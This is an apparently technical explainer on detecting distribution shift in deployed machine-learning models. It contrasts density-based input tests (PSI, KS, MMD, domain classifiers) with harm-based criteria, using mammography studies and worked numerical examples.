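# When a change in a deployed model's inputs matters: task-relevant and density-based detection of distribution shift

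## Background: a fixed model and changing data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to evaluate a machine-learning model (the reference data) and the data the model receives in use (the deployment data). The reference data are labeled, so the model's performance on them is known, but the deployment data usually are not. A deployed model typically stays fixed while the sources of its inputs, such as customers, cameras and diseases, keep changing. Methods for detecting these changes fall roughly into two families. Density-based detection compares the new inputs with the reference inputs without using the model. Task-relevant detection is meant to flag a change only when it affects what the model outputs, how often it errs, or how serious its errors are.

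In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a breast screening programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. Six sites took the images on three makes of device, and one site replaced its device partway through. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged every score of 23 or more, the cut-off that worked best over all the data. This caught 90.5% of the cancers on both Siemens and GE images, but only 65.7% (23 of 35) on Philips images. With so few cancers, the true Philips figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 48% to 81%. The difference in scores is more certain, with a median of 3 on Philips images, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE.

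When a hospital replaces its scanner, the images look different, and whoever runs such software there needs to know whether the model is still accurate. Confirmed diagnoses would show this, but they come late. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) followed women for 39 months after a screen to find out who had cancer. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that banks face a similar delay. They learn of fraud from a later chargeback and of a bad loan months after granting it. Engineers therefore watch the inputs, even though input drift correlates only weakly with loss of performance.

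### The model, the two distributions and the risk

Write f for the fixed model. It takes an input X, such as a mammogram, and returns an output, such as "flag" or "do not flag". Y is the right answer. P is the distribution of pairs (X, Y) under reference conditions, and Q is their distribution in deployment. A loss function puts a cost on each combination of output and right answer, and the model's risk is the average cost:

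R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E_P means the average over pairs from P, and R_Q(f) is the same average over pairs from Q. The simplest loss, 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so the risk is an error rate. The operator can estimate R_P(f) directly from labelled reference data, but for R_Q(f) has only the inputs, without the correct outputs.

The choice of loss can change which set of images has the higher risk. On the counts that Blum and colleagues report, the Philips images have the lower risk under 0-1 loss. The software errs on about 5% of them, compared with about 23% of the Siemens images, because at that cut-off it flags so few healthy women in the Philips group. The Philips risk becomes higher only when a missed cancer counts as much as roughly 120 false alarms or more.

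Density depends only on the inputs. For example, a histogram of average brightness over the reference images has tall bars where the density is high and short bars where reference images are rare. A histogram is impractical for whole images with millions of pixels, so a density-based method has to estimate the density with its own model or compare summaries of the images. Either way, it compares P(X) and Q(X), the distributions of inputs without their labels. A hospital that ran two different AI products on images from the same scanner would therefore get the same density result for both.

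### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of each label for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. Shifts are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. The standard medical example is an update to imaging equipment or software, which *CheXstray* (2022), a paper on monitoring medical imaging AI, classifies as covariate shift. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common, but sick patients' images look the same as before. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) call this prevalence shift in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. In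 concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. A model that predicted deaths from COVID-19 at the height of the pandemic may fail once treatment improves, because patients with the same chest X-ray are then more likely to survive.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, note that a change in how common the labels are normally changes P(X) and P(Y|X) as well. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the women at a clinic have cancer, and that a bright spot appears on the images of 90% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. Spots then appear on 10.8% of images, and a model that flags every spot is wrong about 10% of the women.

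The data might then change in one of three ways. The share of women with cancer might rise to 10% (label shift). A change in who attends might bring in more women with spots, while a woman with a spot remains as likely to have cancer as before (covariate shift). The clinic might start to count a milder condition as disease, so that 5% of the images without a spot now come from women counted as having the disease (concept shift).

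| | Images with a spot | Disease among images with a spot | Disease among images without | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Label shift | 18.0% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Covariate shift | 18.0% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| Concept shift | 10.8% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 14.4% |

The label shift and the covariate shift change the inputs by exactly the same amount, but only one of them changes the error rate, raising it by two-thirds. The concept shift also raises the error rate but leaves the inputs unchanged, so no method that uses only the inputs could detect it.

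An operator also cannot always tell from the inputs which kind of shift has occurred. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When subscribers listen less, their recorded activity falls and they are more likely to leave. Recorded activity also falls if a faulty database join fills in zeros, but the affected users are no more likely to leave than before. The faulty join changes the relation between recorded input and label, so for the model it is concept shift. Similarly, treating the new scanner as a case of covariate shift assumes that a given image means the same thing on both machines, which someone has to check.

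### Tests, alarms and misses

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Its null hypothesis is that they do, and it measures some distance between the sets. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the calculation's other assumptions were all true. The operator raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a level fixed beforehand, often 0.05.

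A p-value is not the probability that the inputs have stayed the same, and it does not measure how far they have moved. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that very minor effects become significant in large samples, and that large effects can go undetected in small, noisy ones. If the share of images with a spot rises from 10.8% to 11.3%, a standard test of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.80 with 500 images on each side. With 100,000 on each side, the same difference gives about 0.0004, even though the clinic and the model's error rate are the same in both calculations.

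The test can raise a false alarm when nothing has shifted, or miss a shift that has occurred. At a level of 0.05, a clinic that tests once a week can expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing shifts. A stricter level reduces false alarms but increases missed shifts. Which alarms count as false also depends on the condition being tested. If a detector is built to find any shift, an alarm on a harmless shift is correct. The same alarm is false in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), where the null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred.

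Everything so far concerns judging a batch of inputs. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead judges whether a single input comes from some distribution other than the reference one. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test with a sample of one. The two judgments can differ. In the invented clinic, the share of images with spots rose from 10.8% to 18%, but no individual image would have looked odd before. An X-ray of a knee among 10,000 mammograms is plainly an OOD input, but it barely changes the statistics of the batch. In *Combine and Conquer* (2024), Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues treat the two as separate tests and consider single-input detection a poor fit for finding distribution shifts. According to *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the reason is that input-by-input methods often fail to capture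 the statistics of the population.

These two literatures also differ in vocabulary. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of single-input methods, uses "semantic (label) shift" chiefly for the arrival of classes that were absent from training, which differs from a change in how common the familiar classes are.

### Have the inputs moved, and does the move affect this model?

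The operator with the new scanner therefore has to ask both whether the inputs have changed and whether the change affects this model. Kozyra and Reinert (2026) argue in *TASTE* that the practical question has to include the second, and results from real scanners support this.

In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) fixed the threshold of a cancer detector on images from Hologic scanners, then ran it on images from three makes of scanner that were new to the model. They measured performance by Youden's index, which is sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy cases left alone) minus one. The index was 0.60 on Siemens images and 0.64 on GE images, but only 0.30 on images from an IMS Giotto scanner. Realigning the model's scores to the old distribution,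 without using labels, raised the Giotto index to 0.65 and changed the other two by less than 0.01. By this measure, only the Giotto scanner seriously harmed performance. By another measure all three did some harm, because the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted on each.

Whether a shift affects a model therefore depends on how its performance is measured. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently on live cases at two British screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks. Yet the system's AUC, the chance that it scores a random cancer above a random healthy case, was 0.98, the same as on the older data. The system still ranked cases as well as before, but its original threshold no longer suited the new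 data. An operator who watched only the AUC would have judged the shift harmless despite the excess recalls.

The distinction between the two questions goes back some way. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, a comparison of shift detectors on image data, separated malignant shifts, which damage a model's predictions, from benign ones, which hardly touch them. They also proposed a rough way to tell which is which:

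1. Train a second classifier, the domain classifier, on half of the data to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs.
2. Check on the other half whether it beats chance. If it does, the inputs have shifted.
3. Pick out the examples it assigns most confidently to the deployment data, and have someone label them.
4. Compare the deployed model's outputs with those labels. If the model does badly, treat the shift as malignant.

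In one experiment, the reference data showed objects at angles from 0 to 175 degrees and the deployment data showed them from 180 to 355. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. Even MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains a shift between its training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a two-sample test distinguished them from the test-set sixes with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The heuristic also classified this shift as harmless.

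The authors conceded that having someone available to supply true labels is a strong assumption, though they needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the examples. Another weakness is that the heuristic uses the most shifted examples, which are not a representative sample of Q. In the invented clinic under label shift, the domain classifier would pick images with spots. The model is wrong on half of those, so the heuristic would report a malignant shift, even though the overall error rate is still 10%. The model has actually improved on images with spots, since it was wrong on 92% of them in the reference data.

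Benign alarms remained a problem after the heuristic was introduced. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, including Rabanser, 2026) still gives them as the reason to look beyond tests on the inputs. The 2018 paper left the user to decide how inaccurate a model must be before a shift counts as malignant.

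## Defining a shift that matters

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turned that decision into a number. The operator fixes a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise in risk, and a shift is harmful if

R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + ε

Any other shift is benign, including one that makes the model slightly worse. They argue that this distinction matters more for raising alarms than the one between covariate shift and label shift, since neither of those necessarily degrades a good model's performance.

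Besides risk, an operator could watch the distribution of the model's outputs or the cost of the decisions that people base on them, since a shift may also change either of these.

### Outputs, errors and costs

Outputs are the easiest to monitor because doing so requires no labels, but a change in them need not mean more errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate a benign label shift with two classes of points in the plane, whose centres lie four standard deviations apart. The positive class shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%. A model that splits the plane halfway between the centres misclassifies 2.3% of each class, so its error rate is 2.3% for any mix. But the share of points it labels positive falls from 69% to 31%. The error rate can also rise while the outputs stay the same, as it did under concept shift in the invented clinic.

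The cost can change while both the outputs and the error rate stay the same. Out of every 1,000 women, the clinic's model originally flags 108, of whom 9 have cancer, and misses 1 who has cancer. It therefore makes 100 errors, of which 99 are needless flags and 1 is a miss. Suppose the clinic now also counts a milder condition as disease, and 10 of the 1,000 women have it, 5 of whom have a bright spot on their images. The model still flags 108 women and makes 100 errors, but these are now 94 needless flags and 6 misses. If a miss counts as much as 50 needless flags, the total cost rises from 149 to 394.

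The clinic could write this cost into the loss, with 50 for a miss and 1 for a needless flag, so that the risk equals the cost. That becomes harder when a decision depends on several outputs. Suppose a model predicts that two routes will take 30 and 40 minutes, and a dispatcher sends a van by the quicker one. If roadworks add 15 minutes to both, each prediction is 15 minutes out, but the van still takes the better route. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong et al., 2025) measures performance in such cases by decision regret, which is how much worse the chosen decision turns out than the best available one, and is zero in this example.

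*Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) points out that a tiny change can also flip a decision when two options are nearly tied. If the model predicts 30 and 31 minutes for two routes and the true times become 31 and 30, the van takes the wrong route. It loses only a minute, though, so a changed decision does not always do much harm.

### Three shifts in numbers

The size of a change in inputs can be a poor guide to the harm it does, as a small example shows. Each input is a pair of independent numbers (x1, x2), both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model predicts the sign of x1 and ignores x2. The label is also the sign of x1, except that when x1 is between −0.5 and 0.5, the label is flipped with probability 0.2. That band contains 38.3% of the inputs, so the model's error rate is 0.2 × 38.3% = 7.7%.

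The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the size of an input shift. If p and q are the densities of the reference and deployment inputs, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the deployment inputs. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

- **Shift A** adds 5 to x2. The KL divergence is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats, which means that a deployment input is typically about 270,000 times as probable under the new distribution as under the old. The error rate stays at 7.7%, because neither the model nor the labels depend on x2.
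- **Shift B** halves the standard deviation of x1. The KL divergence is only ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.32 nats, a typical ratio of 1.4. But 68.3% of inputs now fall in the band with unreliable labels, and the error rate rises to 13.7%.
- **Shift C** leaves the inputs alone and raises the probability of an opposite label in the band to 0.4. The error rate doubles to 15.3%.

| | KL divergence | Positive outputs | Error rate |
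|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 50% | 7.7% |
| Shift A | 12.5 nats | 50% | 7.7% |
| Shift B | 0.32 nats | 50% | 13.7% |
| Shift C | 0 | 50% | 15.3% |

Counting positive outputs would reveal none of these shifts. If the model also reported x1 as a score, the narrower spread of scores would reveal shift B.

Shift B is also hard to detect with any method that looks for improbable inputs, because it moves the inputs towards the centre, where the reference data were densest. The share of inputs with x1 below −2 or above 2 falls from 4.6% to less than 0.01%. In this example, the inputs near the centre are also the closest to the model's decision boundary, where it makes its errors.

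The same mismatch occurs in real pipelines. Leest and colleagues note that a failed join can blank out a whole group of columns with little effect on the model, while a short delay in updating one other feature does serious damage. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) simulated a shift in two variables, only one of which affected the model or the labels. Three input tests they ran for comparison flagged both.

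### How much harm an input shift can do

Under covariate shift, the size of the input change does limit the harm. Take a loss between 0 and 1, and let r(x) be the model's average loss on inputs equal to x. Then r(x) also lies between 0 and 1. Because P(Y|X) stays the same, r is the same function before and after the shift, and the risk is its average over the inputs. So

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = ∫ r(x) [q(x) − p(x)] dx

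This integral is largest when r(x) is 1 wherever q exceeds p and 0 everywhere else. Its value is then the total variation distance (TV) between the input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of inputs. Swapping p and q gives the same limit for a fall in risk. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then links TV to the KL divergence:

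|R_Q(f) − R_P(f)| ≤ TV ≤ √(KL/2)

If the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats, for example, no model's error rate can change by more than one percentage point. This is the best theoretical argument for monitoring the inputs. An operator who knew that the inputs had barely changed and that P(Y|X) was the same would not need to examine the model.

When the distance is large, a small change in the error rate is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. For shift A the TV is 0.99, which allows almost any change in the error rate, and the actual change is zero. For shift B the TV is 0.323 and Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.40, while the error rate rises by 0.06. Knowing where the model errs makes the limit much tighter. In this example r(x) never exceeds 0.2, so the rise under shift B cannot exceed 0.2 × 0.323, or about 0.065, which is close to the actual rise.

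The bound fails under concept shift because r itself changes. Under shift C, the TV between the input distributions is zero, but the error rate still doubles. If the labels came to follow the sign of x2 instead, the model would be wrong half the time on the same inputs. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of the bound with an extra term for the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. For shift C that term is 7.7 points, equal to the rise in the error rate, but the operator needs deployment labels to calculate it.

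The TV is also impossible to measure reliably in practice from samples of arbitrary data. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, cite a proof that if an input can take n values, some pairs of distributions are far apart but practically indistinguishable using samples smaller than about n^(2/3). A ten-pixel greyscale image has 256^10 possible values, so telling such pairs apart would take around 10^16 images.

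### Distances that count only some differences

Kifer and colleagues also considered the TV too sensitive. One number in ten has a 5 in its ninth decimal place. If a shift removed only those numbers, the TV would be 0.1, even though the data would be the same for practical purposes. They proposed the A-distance, which is based on the largest change in probability over a chosen family of sets. Someone monitoring the environment might care only about changes within circles or rectangles on a map. If the family is not too complex, the sample size needed no longer depends on the number of possible inputs.

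Ben-David and colleagues take the family from a class of models. Any two models in the class disagree on some set of inputs. Let d be the largest change in probability over all these sets of disagreement (half of what they call the HΔH-divergence). Then, for every model f in the class,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ

where the risks are error rates, and λ is the lowest combined error, reference plus deployment, that any single model in the class achieves. The operator can approximate d without labels, using a domain classifier like the one in Rabanser and colleagues' heuristic.

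Suppose the class contains all models that compare x1 with a threshold. Two of them disagree when x1 falls between their thresholds, so d depends only on x1. It is 0 for shift A and 0.323 for shift B, where the largest change is in the interval from −0.68 to 0.68. If the class is enlarged to include every straight-line boundary in the plane, some of its models use x2, and d for shift A rises to 0.99, although the deployed model and its error rate stay the same. These distances can therefore be large for a shift that would affect some model in the class but has little or no effect on the deployed one.

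The guarantee is also loose. For shift B with the threshold models, it limits the error rate to 7.7% + 32.3% + 21.3%, or about 61%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. Computing the last term, λ, again requires deployment labels.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the idea to other losses, such as squared error in regression. Their discrepancy distance is the most that the average loss between two models' outputs can change from one distribution to the other, for any pair of models in the class. It can be zero even when the distributions differ. One of their bounds is tighter, at 46% for shift B, but it includes the lowest error that any model in the class can reach on deployment data, which the operator does not know.

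Whether a shift matters also depends on the deployed model's design. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) point out that engineers often build models to withstand particular changes. Convolutional networks, for example, tolerate an object moving across the image. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore call a covariate shift harmful only if it may take the model beyond the range of distributions to which it generalizes.

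Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, start from a decision instead of a class of models. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) explains the calculation:

1. Find the lowest average loss achievable on the reference data with one action for all inputs.
2. Do the same for the deployment data, and for an equal mixture of the two.
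3. Measure how much higher the loss is on the mixture.

If the action is to guess x2 and the loss is squared error, the distance for shift A is large, because the lowest loss is 1 on either distribution and 7.25 on the mixture. If the action is to guess x1, averaging the two differences in step 3 gives a distance of zero for both shift A and shift B, because the mean of x1 does not change. An operator who chose to guess x1 would therefore miss the harm in shift B.

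### The argument for ignoring benign shifts

Seasons, events and trends keep changing the population that a model serves, so the inputs almost never have exactly the reference distribution. A large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant, as in the clinic's counts of bright spots, though the difference may be too small to do any model much harm. For example, if x2 rises by 0.02, the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats, so under covariate shift no model's error rate can change by more than one percentage point. With a million inputs in each sample, however, the expected difference in means is 14 standard errors.

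At Google, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) found in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that statistical tests of distribution change were too sensitive and uninformative at the usual scale of machine-learning data, so they looked for other measures. Comparing new data with a rolling sample of past data does not solve the problem, since it produced too many false alerts in several earlier studies cited by Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023).

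Someone also has to investigate each alarm, and Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that unnecessary alarms delay deployment and make it substantially more expensive. Singh and colleagues add that people who receive many trivial alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

These points favour a criterion based on harm, but the operator has to choose the loss before knowing what will go wrong, and the chosen measure may miss the problem, as AUC did with Google's mammography system. An input test doesn't require an estimate of how much harm errors do, and it may detect a problem that nobody thought to include in the loss. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a factory that makes metal beams, where a change in the distribution of beam strengths can be an early sign of trouble even if the number of defective beams stays the same. Similarly, shift A might come from a broken sensor,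 which would matter for any other model that uses x2.

However, input tests also involve a choice. No finite sample can reveal every difference, so each practical test responds to some differences more than others. Zhao and colleagues show that their decision-based distances include two standard ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) family, as special cases. Using these amounts to choosing a decision task without considering harm. The objection is a good reason to monitor several metrics and keep an input test for diagnosis, but a weaker reason to let the input test alone decide when to intervene.

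In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose using both kinds of test in sequence, first for a change in the data and then, if there is one, for a drop in performance. Since concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, the first stage also includes a test on inputs and labels together, which requires labelled deployment data.

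An alarm based on the average error rate can also miss a large rise within a small group. With a tolerance of ε, the error rate in a group that makes up a share s of the users can rise by ε/s without triggering the alarm if everyone else's stays the same. At a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the error rate in a group of 5% could rise by 40 points.

Singh and colleagues found a milder case in a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The two hospitals extracted the number of emergency visits differently. After the researchers corrected this, they no longer found a significant subgroup drop from covariate shift.

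Their remedy, a method called SHIFT, builds subgroups into the criterion. The operator fixes a tolerance and a minimum subgroup size, and SHIFT searches for any subgroup of at least that size whose loss has risen by more than the tolerance. An ordinary input test is a poor substitute because a change in a small group barely changes the overall distribution. In simulations where the covariate shift affected only one subgroup, SHIFT detected it in 94% of datasets, while a test based on MMD detected it in 46%. However, SHIFT needs labels from both settings, and each simulated dataset had 8,000 examples per setting.

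### Choosing the metric, the subgroups and the tolerance

The metric should depend on the decision the model informs. If the two kinds of error have different consequences, the loss should weight them differently. If the outputs create work, as recalls do, their number should have a separate limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas also require the loss to have an upper limit, because otherwise a very rare and enormous loss could dominate the true average without appearing in the sample. Squared error in a rainfall forecast has a natural upper limit, but financial losses may not.

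For the tolerance, they describe three forms:

- **An absolute rise.** With a tolerance of 5 points, shifts B and C are harmful. With 10 points both are benign, and shift A is benign at any tolerance.
- **A relative rise.** A 10% relative tolerance on an error rate of 7.7% allows a rise of only about 0.8 points.
- **A fixed limit**, such as an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%. None of the three shifts would trigger it.

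A fixed limit suits a model that must meet an outside requirement, while the other two show whether the model has become worse.

For medical models, Dolin and colleagues want the tolerance to reflect a clinically meaningful drop. They cite a review that found only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment, so many operators may never have set a tolerance.

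When the cost of an error is known, the operator can calculate how much the error rate must rise before retraining is worth the money. Suppose retraining costs $50,000 and would restore the original error rate, each error costs $20, and the model will make 100,000 decisions before its next scheduled update. Retraining saves money if the error rate has risen by more than 50,000 / (20 × 100,000), or 2.5 percentage points. If each error cost $200, the threshold would be 0.25 percentage points.

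A tolerance is of little use if the operator has too few labels to detect a rise in error of that size. At an error rate near 10%, an estimate from 100 labelled examples has a standard error of 3 points, and it takes 900 examples to reduce that to 1 point. A clinic that labels 2,000 cases gets about 100 from a group that makes up 5% of its patients, so it can't reliably detect a 2-point rise in that group. It would have to collect more labels from that group, accept a wider tolerance, or combine the group with a similar one.

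The operator should also choose the metrics and subgroups in advance. With 20 independent subgroups, each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if nothing has changed. Someone who looks through enough groups afterwards will nearly always find one that seems to have deteriorated.

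## Testing whether the inputs have moved

An operator who has set a tolerance usually still has to wait for labels, so most monitoring starts with the inputs. Four tests are common: the population stability index, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy and the domain classifier. Each compares a batch of deployment inputs with reference inputs. These tests are density-based when run on the inputs alone, but an operator can also run them on the model's outputs.

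### How the four tests work

Banks popularised the population stability index (PSI) as a check on whether new loan applicants resemble the people in the data behind a credit model. The operator sorts the values of one feature into bins. If bin i holds a share p_i of the reference inputs and q_i of the deployment inputs, then

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

Each term is zero when the two shares are equal and positive when they differ. The sum is the KL divergence between the binned distributions in one direction plus the KL divergence in the other. In the invented clinic, the covariate shift raised the share of images with a bright spot from 10.8% to 18%. With one bin for images with a spot and one for images without, the PSI is

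(0.180 − 0.108) ln(0.180/0.108) + (0.820 − 0.892) ln(0.820/0.892) = 0.037 + 0.006 = 0.043

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. By that rule the clinic has no reason to investigate, even though its model's error rate has risen from 10% to 16.6%.

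The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. Suppose 40% of the reference patients are 50 or younger, but only 25% of the new patients are. The gap at age 50 is 0.15, and the KS statistic is the largest such gap at any age. With n inputs in each sample, the statistic is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 0.19 for 100 inputs per sample and 0.019 for 10,000.

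Both of these tests look at one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features go together. If heights and weights kept their separate distributions but the tall patients were no longer the heavy ones, neither test would register it. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs from 0 to 1, and it combines three averages:

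MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the deployment set) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same distribution, an input is as similar to the other set as to its own, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the software pools the inputs, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the original split did.

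The domain classifier in Rabanser and colleagues' heuristic is trained to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If nothing has shifted, it should get about half of a balanced held-out set right. Suppose it gets 58% right. With 200 held-out inputs, random guessing would do at least this well only about 1.4% of the time, but with 50 it would about 16% of the time. The best accuracy any domain classifier can reach is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, so this test is in effect an attempt to estimate TV.

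The table applies all four methods to the three shifts from the earlier example, where the model predicts the sign of x1. Shift A moves x2, which the model does not use, shift B narrows the spread of x1, and shift C changes only the labels. The values assume unlimited data. The PSI and the KS gap are for the feature that changes. The PSI uses ten bins, each holding a tenth of the reference data. The MMD uses exp(−d²/2) as the similarity of two inputs a distance d apart.

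| | Error rate | PSI | KS gap | MMD² | Best domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Shift A | 7.7% | 14 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 99% |
| Shift B | 13.7% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 66% |
| Shift C | 15.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The harmless shift scores far higher on every measure than the one that raises the error rate by more than three-quarters, and none of the tests detects shift C.

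### Batch size, features and representation

With real data, the verdict also depends on choices unrelated to the shift, most obviously the number of inputs in the batch. When nothing has shifted, sampling noise alone gives an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1)/n, for a batch of n inputs and a much larger reference set. With ten bins, that is 0.18 for a batch of 50, well above the 0.1 cut-off, and 0.0009 for a batch of 10,000.

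The usual cut-offs for the population stability index do not account for sample size. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that practitioners use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or misses. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), banks that follow them will rebuild their models too often when samples are small and not often enough when samples are large. The 2023 paper proposes a replacement that adjusts the critical value to the sample size and the number of risk categories.

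The complaint about large samples is debatable. A fixed cut-off misses small shifts that could be detected with a million applicants, but most such shifts are probably benign, and an operator may prefer not to be alerted to them. However, the 0.1 cut-off is unrelated to harm too, as the clinic's score of 0.043 shows.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms directly. The data were about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting people's earnings. On each of 30 simulated days, a detector compared a fresh batch with the reference data. Both came from the same distribution, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI gave these results, averaged over five runs:

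| Batch size | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

This is one small study on one dataset, so the point at which the alarms stop could be quite different on other datasets. Theory explains part of the pattern. In a batch of 50, the PSI of a single feature exceeds 0.2 by chance about 35% of the time. If any one feature can trigger an alarm and the 14 features are independent, at least one will exceed 0.2 on 99.8% of days. For a batch of 100, the same calculation predicts about 7 days with an alarm, but Singh found 29. One possible reason is that rare categories leave some bins nearly empty, where small changes in the count cause large changes in the logarithm in the PSI formula.

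The KS and MMD tests gave fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. That is oddly low, since even one test a day at the 0.05 level should give about 1.5. The study is therefore better evidence against using the PSI on small batches than for any of the alternatives.

A detector that raises few false alarms is also of little use if it misses real shifts. When Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on as many as 90% of days and the domain classifier on at most 46%. MMD, with its default settings, detected almost nothing. Only one of the 14 features had changed, and a test based on the distance between whole inputs can miss such a change, especially if the other 13 features vary over a larger range.

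Testing each feature separately avoids that problem but produces more false alarms. With 14 independent features, each tested at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm each day is 51%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0036. This makes the tests less sensitive. With 100 inputs on each side, the KS gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.19 for a single feature to 0.25 for 14 features and 0.33 for 1,000. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate KS tests with this correction did about as well on images as a joint MMD test.

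For images, the operator also has to decide what to run the test on. A single pixel means little, so most methods first compress each image into a short list of numbers, called its representation. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on two standard image collections. With 100 deployment images at a time, the MMD test detected 28% of the shifts from the raw pixels and 43% from the output of an untrained compressing network with random weights. The domain classifier, which has to learn its own representation, detected only 21%, though it reached 67% with 10,000 images. The best representation overall was the label classifier's output, so the test partly measures the model's behavior as well as its inputs.

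Compression can also hide a shift completely if the representation leaves out what changed. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, showed how much the choice of network matters. They simulated shifts in a set of 130,486 retinal photographs, collected in California from patients with diabetes, by drawing the deployment images from one subgroup only. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, a domain classifier built on a large network detected a drop in image quality every time, while a small four-layer network detected it 18% of the time. With 100 test images, shrinking the images from 512 pixels across to 96 cut the large network's detection rate from 81% to 45%.

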